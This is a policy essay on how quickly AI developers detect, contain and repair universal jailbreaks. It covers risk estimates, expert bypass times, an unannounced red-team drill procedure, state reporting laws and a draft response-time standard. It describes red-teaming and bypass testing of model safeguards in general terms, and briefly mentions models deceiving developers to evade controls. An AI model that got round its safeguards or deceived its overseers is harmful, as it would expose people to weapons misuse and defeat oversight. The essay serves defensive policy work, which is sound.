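The number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to the time available to respond, as cyberattacks show. OpenAI says that significant help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, but an AI agent can carry these out without waiting for a person or a laboratory. In one of OpenAI's capability tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and wrote a working exploit within 12 hours. Containing a bypass within two days would be good for biology but could be too slow if the bypass unlocked this ability, so the developer also needs monitors that can stop a session in progress.

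Peng and colleagues also ask whether people try a bypass on something mild, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous. If they do, the developer may get a warning before any serious harm, but the warning is easy to miss. For example, OpenAI's two-stage misuse monitor for GPT-5.6 first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so it would probably not escalate a test with a swear word.

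### Turning test results into a deadline

A developer can link harm and speed more precisely by estimating risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The one in this paper concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

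The developer first pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they spend getting past the safeguards. It then estimates the yearly risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *R* is the expected damage (not the repair time used above), *a* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model and with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

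Safeguards reduce the risk by making each stage take longer. Suppose a project needs answers to 90 harmful requests, and a novice can use three a day. With an unprotected model, the novice gets the last answer on day 30. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days in total, the novice gets it on day 90, and many people will have given up by then. A universal bypass removes almost all of the extra 60 days, both for people just starting and for those already partway through.

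Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. With their example settings, the risk crossed the limit three months after the universal bypass appeared. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, so it would act in time. If it can't repair the safeguard by then, it can restrict access to the model.

The three months start when the bypass appears, but the developer's month starts when it identifies the growing risk. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the bypass. A developer with no reliable way to learn of bypasses could miss the three-month deadline even if it finished every repair within its month.

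The method is more useful than the numbers, since Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation also assumes that a bypass does not change how many people attempt an attack, but a widely shared bypass might attract more attackers, and the risk would then cross the limit sooner. However, if every estimate is cautious, the model could constantly predict disaster, which would lead developers to restrict products for no good reason.

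The two-week minimum also excludes the fastest kinds of harm. Clymer and colleagues say a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough to stop these harms, and they leave the problem to future research. Their safety case therefore supports a deadline of weeks only for slow projects by novices. Anthropic's expected repair time of 1 to 10 days would fit within the example's one-month limit.

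### How quickly experts find new bypasses

The time needed to find the next bypass determines how long a repair lasts. The UK AI Security Institute has published the best series of figures on this, although its tests differ in subject and in how much the testers could see.

| Target | Expert time to get past the safeguards | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the earlier one, more than 7 hours for the later one | December 2025 |
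| One model, different subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse, 10 minutes for other harmful content | December 2025 |
| Latest models from different developers | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6, cyber misuse | Often within hours, in every round of testing | July 2026 |

The comparison of two models has attracted the most attention. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The UK AI Security Institute was more careful, limiting the finding to the best-protected models and to certain kinds of request. Davies, who works at the institute, gave figures showing how much protection can vary by subject within a single model. He also said that safeguards vary greatly between developers.

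The 2026 results do not continue the upward trend. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, from The Decoder, reports six hours for GPT-5.5. That is close to the best figure from 2025, as is "within hours" for GPT-5.6. But both results come from tests of cyber safeguards, and the GPT-5.6 testers had privileged access. Biological safeguards may have improved since 2025.

Against such testers, no developer's current repair process is fast enough. If an expert finds a new bypass seven hours after the last one was closed, a two-day repair leaves the system open 87% of the time. To reduce that to 6%, the developer would have to finish each repair in 28 minutes. An attacker without the testers' skill and access would take longer, perhaps much longer, but many attackers can search at once. A developer should estimate *F* from its own records of when new bypasses appeared, and use the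 institute's figures as a pessimistic case.

Evaluators can also measure the difficulty of finding a bypass in dollars instead of expert time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its comparison, reports no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Bypassing Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and bypassing Grok in its weakest subject cost $24. A dollar figure is easier to compare with an attacker's budget, but an attacker could pay less than $14,000, because the few hours that the institute's experts often needed for GPT-5.6 would normally cost far less.

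Bypasses of the strongest systems may be getting harder to find. Four private organisations tested Astra before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI reports that none found a bypass that met its criteria, which require access to forbidden behaviour with little loss of capability. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then added mitigations.

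### An unannounced drill

Real bypasses arrive too irregularly, and with too many disputes about dates, to show reliably how fast a developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response in drills before deployment. A drill on a live product could also test the reporting channel, if the staff who receive the report do not know that it is a drill. It could work as follows:

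1. The developer's leadership agrees to a year of drills with an outside tester but does not learn the dates or techniques. The tester should own no shares in the developer and should earn a bonus for a successful bypass.
2. The tester finds a new bypass, checks that it works across a class of harmful requests, and prepares variants that also work. It gives a sealed, dated copy of everything to an independent organisation.
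3. The tester reports one version through the ordinary channel and keeps the other variants secret. Some drills should start at night or on a weekend.
4. A script retries the reported version from separate accounts. The developer logs when staff open the report, confirm the bypass, contain it and put the replacement into each product.
5. When the developer declares the repair complete, the tester tries the secret variants and a fixed set of harmless prompts. Other testers then spend a day trying to adapt the bypass.
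6. The tester retries everything after one month, after three months and whenever the model changes.

The tester should submit the report soon after finding the bypass, because waiting for an inconvenient moment leaves a real weakness unfixed. If nobody replies within a day or two, the tester should alert leadership, record the failure and end the unannounced part of the drill.

Testers also have to avoid making the repair look worse than it would be in practice. A tester with a universal bypass can ask every question on the list in an hour, but a novice building a weapon may be able to use only a few answers a day. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours in ordinary use. During tests, it also updates them after every three successful answers. A drill could instead limit the tester to three successful answers a day. For an automated cyberattack,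 the limit would have to be much higher.

#### What a drill would cost

Suppose an expert needs 50 to 200 hours to find a suitable bypass, and another 40 hours to prepare variants and run the later tests. At $200 an hour, that comes to $18,000 to $48,000. If five of the developer's staff each spend three days on the response, at $1,500 per person per day, their time adds $22,500. One drill would then cost roughly $40,000 to $70,000, and four a year would cost $160,000 to $280,000.

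These prices are assumptions, but the total is small compared with what large developers already spend on testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that computing time would cost more than $700,000, enough to fund at least two years of quarterly drills.

Harmless users may bear a larger burden, because containment can cause extra refusals. A drill that uses a newly found bypass adds little harm, since the developer would have to contain that bypass anyway. Secretly restoring a weakness that the developer has already fixed would expose users for no benefit, so a drill of that kind should take place on a separate copy of the system.

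#### What a drill cannot show

A few drills a year provide little statistical evidence. If a developer runs four drills and contains every bypass within two days, the share of bypasses it would contain that quickly could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Giving many variants of one bypass to different testers, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, gives a more precise estimate of how often attacks still succeed, but it does not show how the developer would handle a completely different technique.

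A drill also starts with a report, so it cannot show how long the developer would take to notice an attacker who keeps a bypass secret. A separate test could measure this by having the tester use a bypass for a few days before reporting it, asking harmless substitute questions that the monitor should still flag. A single private report also doesn't reproduce the pressure of handling several bypasses at once, or a public one that thousands of people are modifying.

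Drills are hardest to run on the best-protected models, because the tester may not find a bypass. In that case, the developer can install an older classifier with a known bypass on a separate copy of the system and ask staff to fix it. This tests training, evaluation and deployment, but staff who have seen the technique before will probably confirm the bypass and fix the classifier faster than they would for a new one.

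## Turning response time into a standard

Developers can measure their response times and run drills, but they rarely have to. California and New York require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within days, but the states' disclosure and reporting rules set no deadline for repairing a bypassed safeguard.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act covers models of the same size but allows only 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments on 27 March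 2026 to align the act with California's law, which take effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The two deadlines also run from different events. California's runs from discovery. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a deadline that runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A developer in New York therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal decision, as it could under a promise to act "upon confirmation".

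Neither law treats a bypass as an incident in itself. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The laws define that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one event. The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. If a researcher reports a universal bypass for weapons questions before anyone has misused it, the developer doesn't have to report it to either state. Cyberattacks count as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the laws may also not cover an attack in which a criminal uses a bypass and directs each step.

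The public will learn little from the reports that developers do file. California and New York exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual totals, which can't be used to compare companies. California will start publishing them in 2027 and New York in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that developers can show compliance by signing the act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The paper's short summary of these duties includes no deadline for repairing a safeguard.

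The US government has relied on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 rules out a mandatory licence or prior approval for AI models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before they release a model, as Latham & Watkins explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order also creates a clearinghouse, which Alston & Bird describes as a body for finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating their patches. Repairing a model's safeguards is a different job, and none of the three firms mentions a deadline for it. Ten days after the order, however, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable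 5 offline.

| Rule | What the developer has to do | Time limit | Repair deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None in its disclosure and reporting rules |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None in its disclosure and reporting rules |
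| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories supply a safety framework | Not covered by Stelling and colleagues | None mentioned by Stelling and colleagues |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | None for developers | None mentioned by the three law firms |

These rules could change soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's financial regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature for updating SB 53's definitions. New York's regulator might therefore be able to add response-time requirements without a new law. But the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that members of both parties had circulated a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

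### What developers have promised

A developer can set itself a binding repair deadline. California's SB 53 requires any covered developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it responds to critical safety incidents. If a company wrote in its framework that it would contain every universal bypass within two days and then took a week, California could fine it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation but add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The company could also loosen the deadline, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

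This arrangement gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, and they tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. The scores cover only what companies put in writing, so some may well respond faster than their frameworks require. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so more specific promises are possible.

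Anthropic went beyond the two state laws in June 2026, when it promised immediate mitigations for the most severe confirmed bypasses and independent testing of the safeguards it builds in response, but it gave no number of days. The draft severity scale it published the following month has no deadlines for any of its five levels. The company's 2025 estimate that most repairs would take 1 to 10 days was a forecast and is not binding. But Anthropic does want the rules for handling bypasses to become "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers.

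### Repair deadlines in software security

Software companies and their customers already work under fixed time limits. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. This is a reporting deadline, like those in California and New York, but it applies even if the exploitation hasn't hurt anyone. Fines for breaking the act reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

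The hardest part may be deciding when the clock started. In an interview for *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (Zorz, 2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the compliance company Copla, points out that if a customer tells a salesperson about an attack, the company knows about it even if its security team doesn't. He advises each company to define "aware" in one written sentence and to name one person on call who can start the clock at 2am on a Sunday. He also suggests keeping a register of every product version still in use, because the duty covers products that the company stopped selling years ago. An AI developer could easily adopt all of this advice.

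The US government goes further and sets deadlines for repairs. On 10 June 2026, its cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued a directive that makes federal agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off low-risk ones. The deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets. Paubox lists these as whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them full or partial control. Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four, and two weeks or two months for less urgent flaws. CyberScoop adds that agencies must also check whether attackers have already broken in through the most urgent flaws.

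CISA has since used these short deadlines. In October 2026, while hackers were exploiting critical flaws in the programming language PHP, CISA gave agencies until 29 October to install the patches, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

Data on software attacks support a limit of about three days. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. On average, attackers began exploiting a serious flaw three days after it became public, and 71% of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked occurred within the first week. The figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, 43 of them newly that quarter, so they exaggerate the danger of a typical flaw. But they suggest a two-week limit would usually be too late for the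 flaws that matter most. No developer has published similar data on how soon people misuse an AI bypass after it becomes public.

#### Why the deadlines work for software

CISA's deadlines apply to the agencies that use the software. An agency told to patch PHP in a few days doesn't have to write the patch, because PHP's developers have already written it. An AI developer facing a new bypass has to develop, test and deploy the fix itself, and can't know at the start how long that will take.

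However, Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that CISA lets agencies disable a vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of patching it. These are containment measures, and AI developers have equivalents for both. A short deadline therefore transfers well from software to AI for containment, but not for replacement.

Software has several other advantages, as the table shows.

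| What a deadline needs | Software flaws | AI bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| A name for the problem | Each flaw in CISA's catalogue has a public identifier and a due date | No shared identifiers, and a detailed public entry could help attackers |
| A clear test of urgency | Four factual criteria | A draft scale that needs expert judgement and covers only cyber misuse |
| Evidence of misuse | Attacks on many organisations, which security companies can observe | Conversations that only the developer can search |
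| A remedy | Usually a patch; otherwise the agency can disconnect the system | Containment at once, but a replacement that staff still have to build |
| A way to check the repair | Staff can see which version is running | Repeated attempts with many variants, which give only a success rate |
| Someone with the power to enforce it | CISA can direct civilian federal agencies | In the US, no agency with a routine procedure for ordering repairs |

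AI bypasses lack standard names, which makes it hard to check whether a deadline was met. In early December 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 flaws in the catalogue with a due date, of which 75 had fallen due in the previous 60 days. Anyone can look up one of these flaws and ask an agency whether it met the date. But two people discussing an AI bypass may not know whether they mean the same one, as happened with the two bypasses of Fable 5 that became public in the same week. A neutral body could assign each confirmed bypass a number and publish only that number, the affected models, the severity and the dates, which would reveal nothing about the technique.

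Checking a repair is harder for AI safeguards than for ordinary software. A patched program no longer contains the old flaw, but a retrained classifier may still miss, for example, 1% of attempts with the reported prompt and 10% of reworded ones. A deadline for repairing AI safeguards therefore also needs to specify the highest miss rate that counts as a repair.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has already written a standard for the strength of safeguards. In its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, FAR.AI lists widely available kinds of bypass and asks developers to ensure that none of them reliably gets a model to help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Everything needed to meet the standard is public and in use at more than one leading developer. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails it lacks defences its competitors already have, though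 meeting it does not guarantee that a model is secure.

The standard sets no time limit for responding to a report or repairing a safeguard. The researchers tested only models that their developers host.

FAR.AI used the standard to compare four flagship models.

| Model | Universal bypasses in 1,000 random combinations | Universal bypasses in 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
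|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The gap between the top and bottom pairs is too large to be explained by scoring errors. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels for 600 answers and found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed bypasses as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true counts for Gemini and Grok are probably higher. The zeros are less certain, because even if 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or 300,000, could still work, at 95% confidence. The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

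A strength test describes a model only during the week of the test. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, and a technique invented in August could defeat both. The standard would then depend on how fast the two companies responded, but it does not measure response time.

However, FAR.AI could measure response times with little extra work. It gave the companies an unredacted version of its results before publication, so it knows when each one learned of the bypasses. It could retry the same 63 random combinations on Grok 4.5 after 3, 10 and 30 days, along with some it had kept back, and publish the share that still worked. FAR.AI also tested the previous Claude and GPT models but found no universal bypasses in the old or new versions, so only the two versions of Grok show any change over time. An expert's combinations included 10 universal bypasses for biology on Grok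 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other subject Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. This suggests Grok's developer can close a whole class of bypasses between releases, though the results do not show how long that took or why the other subjects didn't improve.

### A draft standard for response time

The following eight clauses are a proposal that no government or company has adopted. They combine existing promises and rules with new parts.

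1. *Reporting channel.* The developer accepts reports of bypasses from anyone, all year, and a person replies within one day. It may require secrecy about prompts and harmful answers, but not about the existence of a bypass that it has repaired.
2. *Severity score.* The developer gives each reported bypass a level within one day. An outside body reviews every score of CJS-3 or CJS-4, a random sample of the others and any score that the reporter or a government disputes. It decides disputes within three days.
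3. *Containment deadline.* The developer contains the bypass within the time set for its level. It may block the technique, restrict who can use the model, switch off a feature or withdraw the model.
4. *Replacement deadline.* The developer installs a tested replacement within a second, longer limit, and then removes the temporary measures. It can get an extension if the outside body agrees that containment is working.
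5. *Independent retest.* Within a week of the repair, an outside tester tries variants that the developer has not seen and a fixed set of harmless requests. If the repair misses the pass mark on either, the clock keeps running from the original report.
6. *Yearly figures.* The developer publishes, for each level, how many bypasses it learned of, what share it contained and replaced on time, how many are still open, and how far false positives rose.
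7. *Drills.* An outside tester runs at least two unannounced drills a year, and the developer includes the results in its yearly figures.
8. *Scope.* The deadlines apply to hosted models from developers above California's revenue threshold. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to host the model first and pass the retest before it releases them.

Several clauses come from existing proposals and commitments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed year-round channels, limited secrecy, independent appeals and published statistics. The levels come from Anthropic's draft scale. CNAS recommended that the government match its response to severity, with options ranging from patching the bypass to checking users' identities and cutting off public access. Clymer and colleagues recommended drills, and Anthropic has already promised to let the government test its new safeguards. The time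 limits below are new, but most of the numbers have a precedent.

| Level | Containment, counted from the report | Replacement, counted from the report | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-4, critical | 1 day | 10 days | Fable 5's withdrawal took under five hours for one customer; Anthropic expected repairs within 10 days |
| CJS-3, high | 3 days | 30 days | CISA's shortest deadline; the one-month limit in Clymer and colleagues' example |
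| CJS-2, medium | 14 days | 60 days | CISA's two-week and two-month deadlines |
| CJS-1, low | None | Next routine update | CISA lets agencies defer low-risk flaws |
| CJS-0, informational | None | None | The scale treats these as no real gain for an attacker |

Since the scale covers only cyber misuse, the standard would also need a temporary rule for biological and chemical weapons. The simplest rule is to treat every universal bypass of safeguards against these weapons as critical until developers agree on a separate scale.

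#### How the draft would have handled two real cases

Under this draft, the dispute over Fable 5 would have been about a score. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which would mean a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0, with no deadline. The government evidently thought the bypass was much more serious. The outside body would have had three days to settle the question by running the technique on other companies' models. If it had decided on CJS-3, Anthropic would have had to contain the bypass, but could have kept the model online with a stricter classifier.

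Three days may be too short for this comparison. Anthropic published its own results after about two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, although coordination may have taken much of that time. An outside body could meet the three-day limit only if it already had staff ready to run the tests and access to the main models.

The universal bypass that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025 would have been an easier case. His screenshots included evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, so xAI would have had one day to contain the bypass. The automated reply would not have counted as an answer. xAI would later have had to publish either the date it fixed the bypass or an admission that the bypass was still open, so outsiders would not have to guess from a 2026 retest whether it had ever responded.

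### Objections to deadlines

A developer can always meet a containment deadline by blocking too much. Suppose a critical bypass in biology appears every 30 days, and each time the developer blocks the whole subject on day 1 and installs the replacement on day 10. Biologists would lose the model for 9 days in every 30. The company would meet every deadline, but some of its customers would move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The draft discourages this by making the developer publish the rise in false positives, but a company will still block too much if it risks a fine for being late and only embarrassment for overblocking. The outside body should therefore be able to extend a deadline when the only measure that would meet it does more harm than the bypass.

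Deadlines could also make developers less willing to hear about bypasses. If the deadline runs from when a report arrives, a company can reduce its risk of missing deadlines by receiving fewer reports. It could close its bug bounty, make its reporting form hard to find, or discourage its own staff from looking for bypasses. This is the most serious objection, because finding a bypass late can add more to the exposure window than repairing it slowly. Letting researchers send a dated copy of each report to the outside body would partly address this, since a developer couldn't postpone the deadline by ignoring a report. Regulators could also reserve fines for developers that hide reports or publish false figures, and count missed deadlines only in the yearly statistics, so that concealing a bypass carries a greater penalty than repairing it slowly.

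Small developers would find the standard expensive. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs at least five full-time people to keep one on duty at all times, before it pays for any testing. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the $500 million revenue threshold would exempt those companies from this standard too. But the legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. A small company could share an on-call service with others or buy its classifiers from a supplier that meets the standard.

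The standard's largest gap is published weights. No deadline can help once a developer has released them, even if the model first passed the retest in the last clause. A strict standard for hosted models might also push some developers to publish weights to avoid it. Attackers who can do everything they need with an open model are unaffected by how fast Anthropic or OpenAI repairs a classifier, so the standard matters most for capabilities that only the best hosted models have.

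### The case for having them anyway

Without shared deadlines and figures, outsiders can't tell which developers respond quickly. In FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, the cost of finding a universal bypass varied more than a hundredfold. Response times may vary just as much, but a hospital or government department choosing between those models has no way to find out. A developer that has spent money on faster repairs also can't credibly prove it.

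Governments without a procedure have to improvise, as the US government did with Fable 5. CNAS argues that a standing process would give officials a reliable reading of the threat before they act, but would leave the decisions to them. It suggests monthly meetings between the government and developers, so that officials know whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. Developers also need a clear point at which they have done enough, and a deadline would provide one. On 12 June 2026, neither Anthropic nor the government could cite a rule to show whether Anthropic's response was adequate.

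These benefits come mostly from the reporting channel, the retest and the yearly figures, which carry fewer risks than the deadlines. It would make sense to require those three clauses first, along with the one-day limit for containing critical bypasses, which a developer can meet by withdrawing the model if nothing else works. The other limits could begin as targets. After a year of published figures, regulators would know whether 30 days is generous or impossible. CISA also phased in its directive, giving agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet its timelines.

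The standard could take effect without a new law. FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could make its Minimal Standard a condition for buying AI systems, and they could add response times to the same contracts. The executive order also directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Insurers could also adopt the standard. Rosanes (2026) notes in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that CISA's deadlines do not bind insurers but may become their benchmark anyway. If a large developer wrote the draft's limits into its own safety framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them.
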